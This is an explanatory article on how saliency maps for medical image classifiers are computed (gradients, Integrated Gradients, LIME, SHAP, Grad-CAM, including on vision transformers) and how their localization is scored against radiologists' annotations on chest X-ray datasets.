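# Reliability of saliency maps in medical imaging

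## What saliency maps are for in medical imaging

A saliency map, or heat map, scores each region of an image by how much it influenced a model's output. Software usually draws the scores as a coloured overlay, with warm colours where the influence was large. In medical imaging the model is most often a classifier, a neural network that takes in a radiograph, scan or photograph and returns a number for each finding on a fixed list, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers have made such maps for chest radiographs, retinal photographs, CT scans and electrocardiograms. Many of the large vendors of chest X-ray software show users where the suspected disease lies. The overlays look similar but have different uses, and how far anyone can rely on one depends on its use.

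### Learning from whole images

Developers train a classifier on a large stock of images, each of which comes with a list of the findings present somewhere in it. These lists are image-level labels. For one image and one finding, let *y* be 1 if the list includes the finding and 0 if it does not, and let *p* be the probability that the classifier outputs. The usual training loss, the binary cross-entropy, is

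$$L = -\,y\log p \;-\; (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

The loss is close to zero when *p* is close to *y*, and grows without limit as *p* approaches the wrong label. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the sum of these losses small. The formula has no term for location in the image, so two classifiers that output the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one raises *p* because of a white patch in the lung and the other because of a letter in the corner of the film.

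The usual network design also leaves location out of the output. A convolutional network computes feature maps, which are grids that record how strongly a visual pattern occurs at each position. Many networks then average each grid down to a single number, weight these numbers and add them up. The sum is the class score, or logit, which another function converts to a probability between 0 and 1. Averaging discards the positions, so the classifier outputs "pneumothorax, 0.93" without a location. The feature maps still hold spatial information before they are averaged, and several saliency methods start from them.

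Researchers usually grade a classifier by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random image with the finding gets a higher score than a random image without it. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. It is calculated from only the scores and image-level labels, so a high AUROC does not show which part of the image produced the scores.

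### Why outlines are scarce

Image-level labels take little work to produce because hospitals already store a radiologist's written report with each image. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, extracted labels from reports in the archive of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They used two text tools to find disease names, then applied grammatical rules to discard mentions that were negated or hedged. Their first release held 108,948 frontal chest radiographs with labels for eight findings. The enlarged version, NIH ChestX-ray14, holds 112,120 images with labels for 14. The labels are usable but contain errors. In a check against 2,435 reports that human annotators had already coded, the method found 91% of the labels overall but only 40% of the masses. At Stanford, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, used a similar method to label 224,316 radiographs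 of 65,240 patients, adding a third label, "uncertain", for findings that the report neither confirmed nor ruled out. Radiologists labelled only the small validation and test sets by looking at the images.

Someone with medical training has to draw the contour of a finding, because text mining cannot produce one. This rules out the crowd workers who annotate everyday photographs. Wang and colleagues considered it impractical, for the time being, to draw boxes on every image. A radiologist drew boxes around the findings on 983 of their images, less than 1% of the total, and the team reserved those boxes for testing.

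*VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2022) gives an idea of how much work better labelling takes. Physicians' time is expensive, and several have to agree on a finding to remove individual bias. Seventeen radiologists, each with at least eight years of experience, drew boxes around 22 kinds of finding on 18,000 radiographs from two Vietnamese hospitals. Three radiologists read each of the 15,000 training images and five helped label each of the 3,000 test images, for a total of 60,000 readings. The training set still contains only 58 images on which the majority saw a pneumothorax.

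Other sets of expert markings are smaller or cover a single finding:

- CheXlocalize, by Saporta and colleagues, adds pixel-level outlines of ten findings to CheXpert images. The development part has 885 outlines on 234 images, and the test part has 668 images.
- SIIM-ACR Pneumothorax outlines one finding on NIH radiographs. The team behind it, in *Crowdsourcing pneumothorax annotations using machine learning annotations on the NIH chest X-ray*, found labelling so slow that they had AI models draft annotations for people to review.
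- RSNA Pneumonia, from a 2018 challenge of the Radiological Society of North America, covers 30,000 NIH images and boxes the lung opacities that might be pneumonia.

This shortage explains much of the appeal of heat maps. They extract a location from a classifier trained on labels alone, which seems to remove the need for annotations like those 17 radiologists produced for VinDr-CXR.

### CheXNet and the heat map as evidence

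An early and prominent example shows how researchers first put the maps forward. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, trained a 121-layer network on ChestX-ray14 and reported that it detected pneumonia better than practising radiologists did. The comparison used 420 radiographs and the F1 score, which combines the share of positive calls that are right with the share of true cases caught. The network scored 0.435 and four radiologists averaged 0.387. (Nobody had a biopsy or a final diagnosis to go by: each reader's labels served in turn as the standard for the others.)

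CheXNet outputs a disease probability and a heat map. The paper describes the heat map as "localizing the areas of the image most indicative of pneumonia" and supports this with a figure of six radiographs overlaid with their heat maps, captioned by one of the radiologists. All six predictions are correct, and according to the captions, the model located the diseased area each time, including a nodule in the left lung, two large masses, and an enlarged heart. The paper reports the AUROC for each of 14 findings, but it does not report how often the highlighted region falls on the disease or explain how the team chose the six examples.

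The captions also combine a claim about where the disease is with a claim about how the model reached its diagnosis. The caption for a patient with pneumonia in two lobes describes the model as detecting the disease there "to arrive at the pneumonia diagnosis". A radiologist can check by eye that the overlay covers the diseased lobes, but can't tell from the overlay whether the network used those lobes to reach its diagnosis, because that depends on the network's arithmetic.

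By 2017, Wang and colleagues had already run a stricter test of location by scoring their own heat maps against the 983 boxed images. Even under the most lenient rule they tried, the maps located fewer than half of the pneumothoraces. Such measurements were rare. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review written for radiologists, cites a survey of 490 deep learning studies in radiology published between January 2016 and January 2021. Of these, 179 included some form of explanation, and one used a formal measure of the explanation's quality.

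### Three uses and the evidence each needs

The simplest use of a saliency map is to locate the finding. A radiologist who sees "lung nodule, 0.88" wants to know where to look, and a researcher may want rough outlines without paying for them. The evidence for this use is how closely the maps agree with outlines or boxes that experts drew on images kept out of training. A helpful benchmark is how closely other radiologists' markings agree with the same reference, and on chest radiographs the maps have generally fallen short of it. A map that reliably marks the nodule serves this purpose even if the classifier based its probability on something else in the image.

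Developers, and hospitals deciding whether to buy a classifier, instead want to check that it does not rely on a shortcut. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the disease itself, such as a hospital's marker on the film. For this check, the map has to highlight whatever the classifier used, even if that is outside the lesion. The evidence that it does so has to come from experiments in which the researchers know what the classifier used, or have changed it, and can see whether the map changes to match. A method that always highlighted the diseased tissue would score perfectly on location but be useless for this check, because it would hide every shortcut.

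A clinician may also use a saliency map to decide how far to trust one prediction for one patient. The map should raise the clinician's confidence when the classifier is right and lower it when the classifier is wrong. The 2026 review uses the term "calibrated trust" for neither accepting the output blindly nor dismissing it by reflex. To establish that maps can support this kind of trust, researchers have to show more than an average over a thousand images. They have to show that the maps of wrong predictions look different from the maps of right ones, and that clinicians who see the maps make better decisions than those who do not. Saporta and colleagues grant that saliency methods have helped people develop and understand models, but conclude that the methods are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. They base this conclusion mainly on localization scores,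 which are only indirect evidence for this use because a well-placed map can accompany a wrong prediction.

### One radiograph, four properties

One of CheXNet's six radiographs shows how a convincing overlay can hide what a classifier relies on. The patient has a right-sided pneumothorax, meaning that air has entered the space between the lung and the chest wall and the lung has collapsed. The patient also has a chest tube, which a doctor has put through the chest wall to let the air out. According to the caption, the model detects "the abnormal lung". But the tube is also visible, and a classifier could do well on such images by detecting the tube.

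*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence for that possibility. It examined a reproduction of CheXNet whose AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87. A radiologist reviewed the test images and found that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a tube. The AUROC was 0.94 on those cases and 0.77 on the rest, the untreated patients whose lives may depend on the diagnosis. This gap could partly reflect easier cases or cleaner labels among the treated patients. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence, because it found higher confidence on images with a tube whether or not a pneumothorax was present.

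A heat map for this radiograph can be judged on at least four properties. The table judges three possible maps on three of them: localization, plausibility and faithfulness. Localization is how well the bright region matches the place that experts marked, here the pocket of air. Plausibility is how sensible the map looks to a medical expert. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the classifier used, whether or not that makes medical sense.

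| Bright region | Localization | Plausibility | Faithfulness if the classifier used the tube | Faithfulness if the classifier used the air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tube | Poor | Low | High | Low |
| The pocket of air | Good | High | Low | High |
| The whole right side of the chest | Loose | Fairly high | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

The map of the air pocket is troublesome because it would satisfy a radiologist and score well against an outline whether or not it was faithful to the classifier. The 2026 review regards a plausible but unfaithful map as arguably worse than a faithful map of a shortcut, because nobody can spot the fault by inspection. The map of the tube looks wrong and scores poorly, but if the classifier did use the tube, it is the only one of the three from which a developer could discover the problem. The broad map covers both the tube and the air, so it is easy to accept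 at a glance but does not show which of them the classifier used.

The fourth property, stability, is how little the map changes when something that should not matter changes, so assessing it requires more than one map. Researchers may train the same architecture a second time and compare the two maps (repeatability), train a different architecture on the same data (reproducibility), or alter the image so slightly that the prediction stays the same. Suppose a hospital's supplier retrains its classifier, and this patient's probability remains 0.93, but the bright region moves from the air to the tube. The method may be erratic, or the two classifiers may use different evidence, in which case both maps are faithful and the instability is in the classifiers. A clinician who sees both maps cannot tell which explanation is correct. A map that stays the same is not necessarily faithful, because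 a method that only traced strong edges would highlight this tube every time, whatever the classifier had learned.

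## How the maps are computed

Whether a heat map traces edges or reflects what the classifier learned depends first on how the map is computed. Each method below takes a trained classifier, one image *x* and one finding, and returns a grid of numbers that software displays as colours. Some methods differentiate the class score for the finding, *z*(*x*), with respect to the pixels. Others alter the image and record how the score changes, and others combine the network's last feature maps.

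### Plain gradients and SmoothGrad

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a case where the answer is obvious. If the class score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it:

$$z(x) \approx w^{\top}x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}.$$

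Each pixel's weight is the partial derivative of the network's score with respect to that pixel. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of these derivatives in one backward pass through the network. For a grey-scale image, the map shows the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel. Larger values mark pixels where a small change would affect the score more.

The resulting map has the same resolution as the image and usually looks like a scatter of bright specks, somewhat denser over the object. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) considered two explanations for the specks. The map may accurately show that the network depends on pixels scattered across the image, or the derivative may fluctuate so sharply that its value at any one image means little. To support the second explanation, they shifted an image by an amount too small for a person to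 see. The classifier still labelled the image correctly, but the derivatives at a single pixel changed considerably. Such jumps are unsurprising in networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, because the class score then has kinks where its derivative changes abruptly.

Their remedy is to add random noise to the image *n* times, compute a gradient map for each noisy copy, and average the maps:

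$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M(x+\varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

SmoothGrad maps looked best with noise at 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range, and averaging over more than 50 noisy copies of the image changed little. The maps have fewer stray specks and more coherent shapes. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they judged the maps by eye on a sample of 200 images. A cleaner map is easier to read, but the smoothing could also have removed something the network used.

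The same paper describes how much a map's appearance depends on the way software displays the derivatives. Two programs can draw quite different maps from the same numbers. Taking absolute values discards the sign, which shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. A few pixels often have derivatives far above the rest, so the map may come out almost entirely black unless the software caps them (the paper suggests at the 99th percentile).

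### Integrated Gradients and XRAI

The derivative of a classifier's score can be zero at a pixel that strongly affects the score. Suppose the score depends on one input through *f*(*x*) = min(*x*, 1), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the derivative is zero, although setting *x* to zero would reduce the score from 1 to 0. This is called saturation, and it could happen whenever an image contains more than enough evidence for a finding.

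Sundararajan, Taly and Yan dealt with it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) by adding up gradients along a path. Their method, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline image *x′*, often a completely black one. It blends the baseline gradually into the real image and collects the gradient on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

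In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 − 0 gives 1, which is the whole score. This is an instance of a general property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = z(x) - z(x').$$

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of the values. A pixel with a value of 0.3 accounts for 0.3 units of the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. A computer has to approximate the integral with a finite number of steps. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) used 25 steps for chest radiographs in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*.

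Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but how that sum is divided among the pixels depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero at every black pixel, so black pixels never appear on the map. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly recognizes a black ball on a white background, but whose map never highlights the ball. Air is dark on a radiograph, so a black baseline shrinks the values in the air pocket of a pneumothorax. The same factor tends to make the maps look sharper than plain gradients, but some of that sharpness may come from edges in the original image rather than the classifier.

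XRAI turns these fine-grained values into regions. Arun and colleagues describe it as starting from a baseline image and repeatedly adding the regions that bring the largest gain in attribution. It ranks whole patches of the image, so the map shows a few solid areas instead of scattered dots. That suits comparison with an expert's outline, and XRAI localized best of the eight methods Arun and colleagues tested.

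### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg and colleagues proposed guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). It takes the same inputs as the plain gradient and also needs one backward pass, but it changes what happens at each ReLU. Plain backpropagation blocks the gradient wherever the unit's input was negative on the way forward. An earlier method, the deconvnet, blocks it wherever the gradient arriving from the layer above is negative. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), guided backpropagation applies both rules. Four units are enough to show the difference:

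| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input on the forward pass | 3 | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| Gradient arriving from above | 5 | −2 | 4 | −1 |
| Plain backpropagation passes down | 5 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Deconvnet passes down | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes down | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network repeats this at every layer. A pixel stands out only if it is connected to the score by at least one path on which every unit is active and every derivative is positive (*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2023). Most pixels have no such path and end up at zero, so the map looks crisp, like a pencil drawing of the image.

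With guided backpropagation, however, the numbers are no longer derivatives of the class score. Unit 2 in the table carried evidence against the finding, which the method discarded. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, applied the method to a photograph of a cat and a dog and got nearly the same map for both animals. If that happened on a radiograph, the maps for an enlarged heart and for fluid around the lung would look nearly the same to a radiologist. Smilkov and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps for some images but failed on others, especially those with a uniform background.

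### Covering and removing parts of the image

A more direct approach is to change the image and run the classifier again. Zeiler and Fergus did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) by covering portions of the image. For each region *r*, the occlusion map records the fall in the score:

$$M(r) = z(x) - z(x \text{ with } r \text{ covered}).$$

Occlusion needs no gradients or access to the network's weights. It produces a blocky map about as coarse as the patch used to cover parts of the image. Bhati, Neha and Amiruzzaman (2024), in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques*, cite its use on retinal scans and identify the computation it requires as its main drawback. A patch 32 pixels wide that moves 16 pixels at a time across a 320-pixel radiograph has 19 positions in each direction, so one map takes 361 runs of the classifier. Halving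 the step to 8 pixels increases this to 1,369 runs.

The plain square that occlusion places over a lung is unlike anything in the training images, so the score may change because of the square rather than what it hides. Occlusion can also miss redundant evidence. Suppose a classifier gives a pneumothorax score of 1 if it detects a chest tube or a pocket of air, and 0 otherwise. In an image with both, covering only one leaves the other visible, so the score stays at 1 and the occlusion map is blank.

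LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) covers several regions at once. It first divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels of similar brightness, and then blanks out random combinations of them. Let $s_j$ be 1 if superpixel *j* is visible and 0 if it is not. LIME fits a linear model to the scores of the altered images,

$$z(x_s) \approx \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j s_j,$$

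and gives more weight in the fit to altered images that stay close to the original. The map colours each superpixel by its coefficient $\beta_j$, so it looks like a mosaic with irregular tiles. In the example of the tube and the air, a fit to all four combinations with equal weights gives each of them 0.5. The linear model is only approximate, however. It predicts 1.25 when both are visible, although the true score is 1.

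SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among the members of a team. It adds the regions one at a time, notes how much the score rises when region *j* joins those already present, and averages that rise over every possible order. If *m* is the number of regions and *v*(*T*) is the score when only the regions in the set *T* are present, the value of region *j* is

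$$\phi_j = \sum_{T \not\ni j} \frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{j\}) - v(T)\big].$$

The tube raises the score by 1 if it is added first and by 0 if the air is already there, so its value is the average, 0.5. The air also gets 0.5, and the two values add up to the full score. Twenty regions have more than a million subsets, so the exact calculation quickly becomes impractical and software has to estimate the values.

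How SHAP values are estimated can change what the map looks like. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used an estimator called expected gradients, which repeats the Integrated Gradients calculation at random points between the patient's image and a background set of other images, then averages the results. The background set was 50 radiographs drawn from the NIH test set. The resulting map has a value for every pixel, so it doesn't look like a mosaic. It depends on which patients are in the background set instead of on a single black baseline.

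Bhati and colleagues describe LIME as light enough for real-time use. Chapagai and colleagues found that both LIME and SHAP required so much computation that they applied them to at most 500 radiographs per hospital site. They used 1,000 altered images for each LIME map and 100 samples for each SHAP map.

### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that the common network design, which averages its last feature maps before computing the class score, already contains a map. For feature maps $A_k$ with *H* rows and *W* columns, weights $w_k$ for the finding and a bias *b*, the class score is

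$$z = b + \sum_{k} w_k \,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} A_k(u,v).$$

The bias is a constant that does not depend on the image. Because the formula consists only of sums, the order does not matter, and the sum over positions can go on the outside:

$$z - b = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\Big[\sum_k w_k A_k(u,v)\Big].$$

The expression in square brackets is a number for each position, and these numbers make up the class activation map, *M*(*u*, *v*). Multiplying both sides by *HW* gives the identity

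$$\sum_{u,v} M(u,v) = HW\,(z-b).$$

Added up over all positions, the map equals the number of positions times the class score minus its bias. (Zhou and colleagues added up each feature map instead of averaging it and set the bias to zero, so their map adds up to the score itself.)

A class activation map requires this particular design. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted a map for any convolutional network and took the weights from gradients instead. Their method, Grad-CAM, computes how strongly the score responds to each feature map, averages that over all positions, and keeps only the positive part of the weighted sum:

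$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial z}{\partial A_k(u,v)}, \qquad L(u,v) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(u,v)\Big).$$

In a network that ends in averaging and a linear layer, the derivative is $w_k/(HW)$ at every position. Grad-CAM is then the class activation map with its negative values set to zero and the rest divided by $HW$. Chapagai and colleagues checked this on eight radiographs and found that, apart from the constant factor, the two calculations differed by at most 0.000015, against a peak value of 31.25. In other networks the gradient weights are only a local approximation, and the identity does not hold.

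A grid of two rows and two columns shows what dropping the negative values does. Channel *A* is 4 at top left and 0 elsewhere, and has a weight of 1. Channel *B* is 2 at both right-hand positions and 0 elsewhere, and has a weight of −1. The class activation map is

$$M = 1\cdot\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} - 1\cdot\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

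Its values add up to 0. The averages agree, since both channels average 1, and 1 − 1 leaves a class score equal to the bias. The evidence for the finding at top left and the evidence against it on the right cancel exactly. Grad-CAM gives

$$L = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and the software, which usually stretches each map to the full colour range, paints a bright corner. With a bias of −3, the classifier would put the probability of the finding at about 5%, and the corner would be just as bright. A second image with channel *A* unchanged and channel *B* empty would have a score one point higher and exactly the same Grad-CAM map.

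Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because, in photographs, they tend to belong to other objects, and keeping them made localization worse. This is sensible for locating an object, but it removes the regions that lowered the score, which matter to someone who wants to know why a classifier gave a low one.

The identity also limits what a map can add to the score. Chapagai and colleagues call the class activation map a spatial rearrangement of evidence that the score already summarizes, so it is not an independent measurement. If a classifier mistakes a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung, the map will show the evidence that produced the high score, and a clinician who takes the bright patch as confirmation counts the same evidence twice. The map does show where the evidence lies, so a bright patch over a hospital's marker could still reveal that the classifier is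 using a shortcut.

The identity divides the score among positions in the last feature maps, not among pixels. Each position responds to an area of the image called its receptive field, which in a deep network is much larger than the square that marks it on the overlay. The pixels that caused a bright square may therefore lie outside it.

### A coarse grid over a whole radiograph

The last feature maps are small. DenseNet-121, the network design behind CheXNet, reduces a radiograph of 320 by 320 pixels to a grid of 10 by 10 positions, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. The network in Selvaraju and colleagues' main examples has a grid of 14 by 14. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image by interpolation, which turns the squares into smooth blobs but adds no information.

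If the radiograph covers a field 40 cm wide, each square of the 10 by 10 grid is 4 cm across. A round nodule 1 cm in diameter would fill about a twentieth of one square. On a 14 by 14 grid, the squares are just under 3 cm across and the nodule would fill about a tenth of one. Even if the classifier used only the nodule, the map could not show its outline. The map's brightest point might also miss the nodule, because ordinary bilinear interpolation always puts the peak at the centre of a square, and the nodule may be near a corner. An enlarged heart spans many squares, so it has neither problem. A poor score on small findings can therefore result from the grid alone, even if the map is faithful.

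Zhou and colleagues found signs that a finer grid helps a network locate objects in everyday photographs. They removed the last layers of a network called GoogLeNet, which raised its grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14, and added a new convolutional layer. Classification error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%, but localization error fell from 60.1% to 56.4%. They attributed the better localization to the finer grid, although the other changes to the network may also have contributed.

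Taking Grad-CAM from an earlier layer also gives a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that these maps distinguish less well between classes. To get a sharper map, they proposed Guided Grad-CAM, which enlarges the Grad-CAM map and multiplies each pixel by the matching pixel of the guided backpropagation map. The result shows fine lines inside the region Grad-CAM highlights, but these lines come entirely from guided backpropagation, so the sharper picture does not mean that Grad-CAM has located anything more precisely.

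### Grad-CAM on vision transformers

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps for Grad-CAM to combine. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a token, which is a list of numbers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information between tokens. The standard design adds a class token that doesn't correspond to any patch and computes the class scores from that token alone.

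To compute a Grad-CAM map from a vision transformer, one has to choose what to use in place of the feature maps. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six candidates in each layer, including the tokens before attention, the attention weights, and the output of the small network that follows attention. The weights $\alpha_k$ can come from the gradients averaged over the patch tokens or from the gradient at the class token. Attention runs in several parallel heads, and negative values can be removed before or after summing the heads. The software then arranges the values of the patch tokens in a grid, on the assumption that each token still represents its own patch after many rounds of mixing.

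ViT-B/16, a standard model, has 12 layers. With 6 candidates and 2 kinds of weight, that already gives 144 maps for one image and one class. Wall and colleagues drew the maps for a photograph of a terrier. Some highlighted the dog, others its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the expected map. Maps from the middle layers often looked more convincing than those from the last, so researchers can easily pick the most pleasing map, even without meaning to.

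Some of the last-layer maps were nearly blank because the score depends only on the class token, which the patch tokens no longer affect after the last attention step. The gradient of the score with respect to those patch tokens is therefore zero, and so is any weight computed by averaging those gradients.

Two chest radiograph studies both call their method Grad-CAM but apply it at different points in the same model, ViT-B/16. Chapagai and colleagues used the tokens just before attention in the last layer, where the patches can still affect the score. Shahi and Bagale (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays*, used the output of the last layer's final step and averaged the gradients over the patch tokens. This gives a blank map unless the part of the model that computes the score also reads the patch tokens, which it doesn't in the standard design.

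Chapagai and colleagues put little trust in their own version of Grad-CAM. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. Grad-CAM's scores correlated only weakly with those of LIME and SHAP (0.08 to 0.22), while LIME and SHAP correlated with each other at 0.51 to 0.62. For the transformer, they treated LIME and SHAP as the reference methods.

For readers to know which map was computed, a paper has to state at least which layer was used, what replaced the feature maps, where the gradients came from and how they were combined. Wall and colleagues found 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a vision transformer. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, 26 either justified their adaptation or named earlier work that had adapted the method, and 17 cited only a software library. The search covered two open collections of conference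 papers and one engineering journal, so the shares in medical journals may differ.

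## How a map is scored against expert annotations

To measure localization, researchers compare a heat map with a reference annotation, the outline or box that an expert drew around the finding on the same image. Software usually has to turn the map's smooth colours into a definite region first, and a formula then scores the match. Two teams that handle these steps differently can give the same map very different scores.

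### Outlines and boxes

For the CheXlocalize test images, Saporta and colleagues asked two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, to outline the findings. A panel of five had already agreed which findings each image showed, so the two radiologists only had to locate them. They outlined every instance, so fluid around both lungs got two outlines. For medical devices, they were told to include pacemakers, catheters and tubes but to ignore ECG wires and external stickers. A map that highlighted an ECG wire would therefore score lower, even if the classifier had used the wire.

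The released NIH file contains 984 boxes on 880 images, according to *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026). A single radiologist drew each box after seeing the keyword that text mining had extracted from the report. Because each finding was annotated only once, nobody can tell from the file how much another radiologist would have disagreed.

A box also includes healthy tissue. If a finding occupies four pixels in a diagonal line, like the thin rim of air in a small pneumothorax, an outline contains only those four pixels. The smallest upright box around them measures 4 by 4 pixels, and 12 of its 16 pixels are healthy. Arun and colleagues consider boxes an easier target because they have simple shapes and cover everything an outline would and more. Chapagai and colleagues scored their classifiers against outlines at Stanford and against boxes at the NIH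 and in Hanoi, so some of the difference in scores between hospitals may come from the type of annotation.

### Turning the map into a region

Saporta and colleagues enlarged each map to the size of the radiograph, rescaled its values to run from 0 to 1, and kept the pixels above a threshold. They set the threshold by Otsu's method, which splits the pixels into a bright group and a dark group that differ as much as possible. If a threshold *t* puts a share $\omega_1$ of the pixels in the bright group, with mean value $\mu_1$, and a share $\omega_0$ in the dark group, with mean value $\mu_0$, the method picks the *t* that maximizes

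$$\sigma_B^2(t) = \omega_0\,\omega_1\,(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2.$$

Suppose a map of the 100-pixel radiograph gives the four diseased pixels a value of 1, the other 12 pixels in the 4 by 4 square a value of 0.6, and the remaining 84 a value of 0. The between-class variance is 0.84 × 0.16 × 0.7² = 0.066 for a threshold between 0 and 0.6, and 0.96 × 0.04 × 0.925² = 0.033 for a threshold between 0.6 and 1. Otsu's method chooses the threshold with the larger variance, so it keeps the whole square, although a threshold of 0.7 would have isolated the diseased pixels.

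Researchers can instead tune the threshold. Saporta and colleagues also tried values from 0.2 to 0.8 on their validation images and kept the one that gave the best overlap for each finding. Tuning requires expert outlines, which heat maps were supposed to make unnecessary, and these have to come from images not used for the final score. In Saporta's study, the two approaches led to similar conclusions. On the NIH boxes, however, Qiu found that changing the threshold could shift a score by more than most of the improvements papers report for new methods. The NIH set has no separate boxes for tuning, and Qiu acknowledges making every design choice for a new method on the same boxes used to score it.

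If the reference is a box, the map's region has to be converted to a box too. When the region is in several pieces, this requires a rule, such as drawing the box around all of them or only around the largest. Qiu found that the choice of rule also changed the scores considerably, and that how much it lowered them depended on how fragmented the region was. Fine-grained methods cause a similar problem even when the reference is an outline, because their bright pixels are scattered. Saporta and colleagues smoothed each Integrated Gradients map with a filter 100 pixels wide before measuring overlap, so the score reflects both the method and the filter.

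### Intersection over union

Let *M* be the map's region and *R* the reference annotation. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pixels they share by the number they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M\cap R|}{|M\cup R|}.$$

In the 100-pixel example, the 16-pixel square contains all four diseased pixels. Recall, the share of the finding that the region covers, is a perfect 4/4. Precision, the share of the region that is diseased, is only 4/16, and the IoU is also 4/16, or 0.25. If the square moves two columns to the right, it covers just two diseased pixels. The two regions then cover 16 + 4 − 2 = 18 pixels together, and the IoU falls to 2/18. Scoring the same squares against the box instead of the outline gives much higher numbers:

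| Map region | Reference | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square over the finding | 4-pixel outline | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Square over the finding | 16-pixel box | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square moved two columns | 4-pixel outline | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Square moved two columns | 16-pixel box | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

A region ρ times as large as the reference cannot have an IoU above 1/ρ, however well placed it is. In Qiu's measurements on the NIH boxes, the median box from a class activation map was 5.92 times as large as the radiologist's, and the median Grad-CAM box was 2.80 times as large. Boxes of those sizes cannot exceed an IoU of 0.17 and 0.36, respectively. Many papers report the share of cases whose IoU reaches a pass mark, such as 0.1 or 0.5. A class activation box of median size would always fail at 0.5. Some papers divide the overlap by the area of the predicted box alone,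 which leaves the same limit on oversized boxes and also rewards tiny ones, since a single pixel anywhere on the finding would score 1.

### Hit rate

The pointing game disregards the extent of the finding. It takes the brightest pixel of the map and counts a hit if that pixel lies inside the reference annotation. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, gives the score as

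$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}.$$

The 16-pixel square has an IoU of 0.25, but it counts as a hit if its peak is on one of the four diseased pixels. Saporta and colleagues show a similar case in a patient with fluid around the lung, where the map's region barely overlaps the reference outline (IoU 0.078) but its peak lies inside. In their example of an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the structures around it), the IoU is 0.682 but the chosen point falls outside the outline. They recommend reporting both metrics, because the hit rate better captures whether two readers have the same abnormality in mind, while IoU measures how well their boundaries match.

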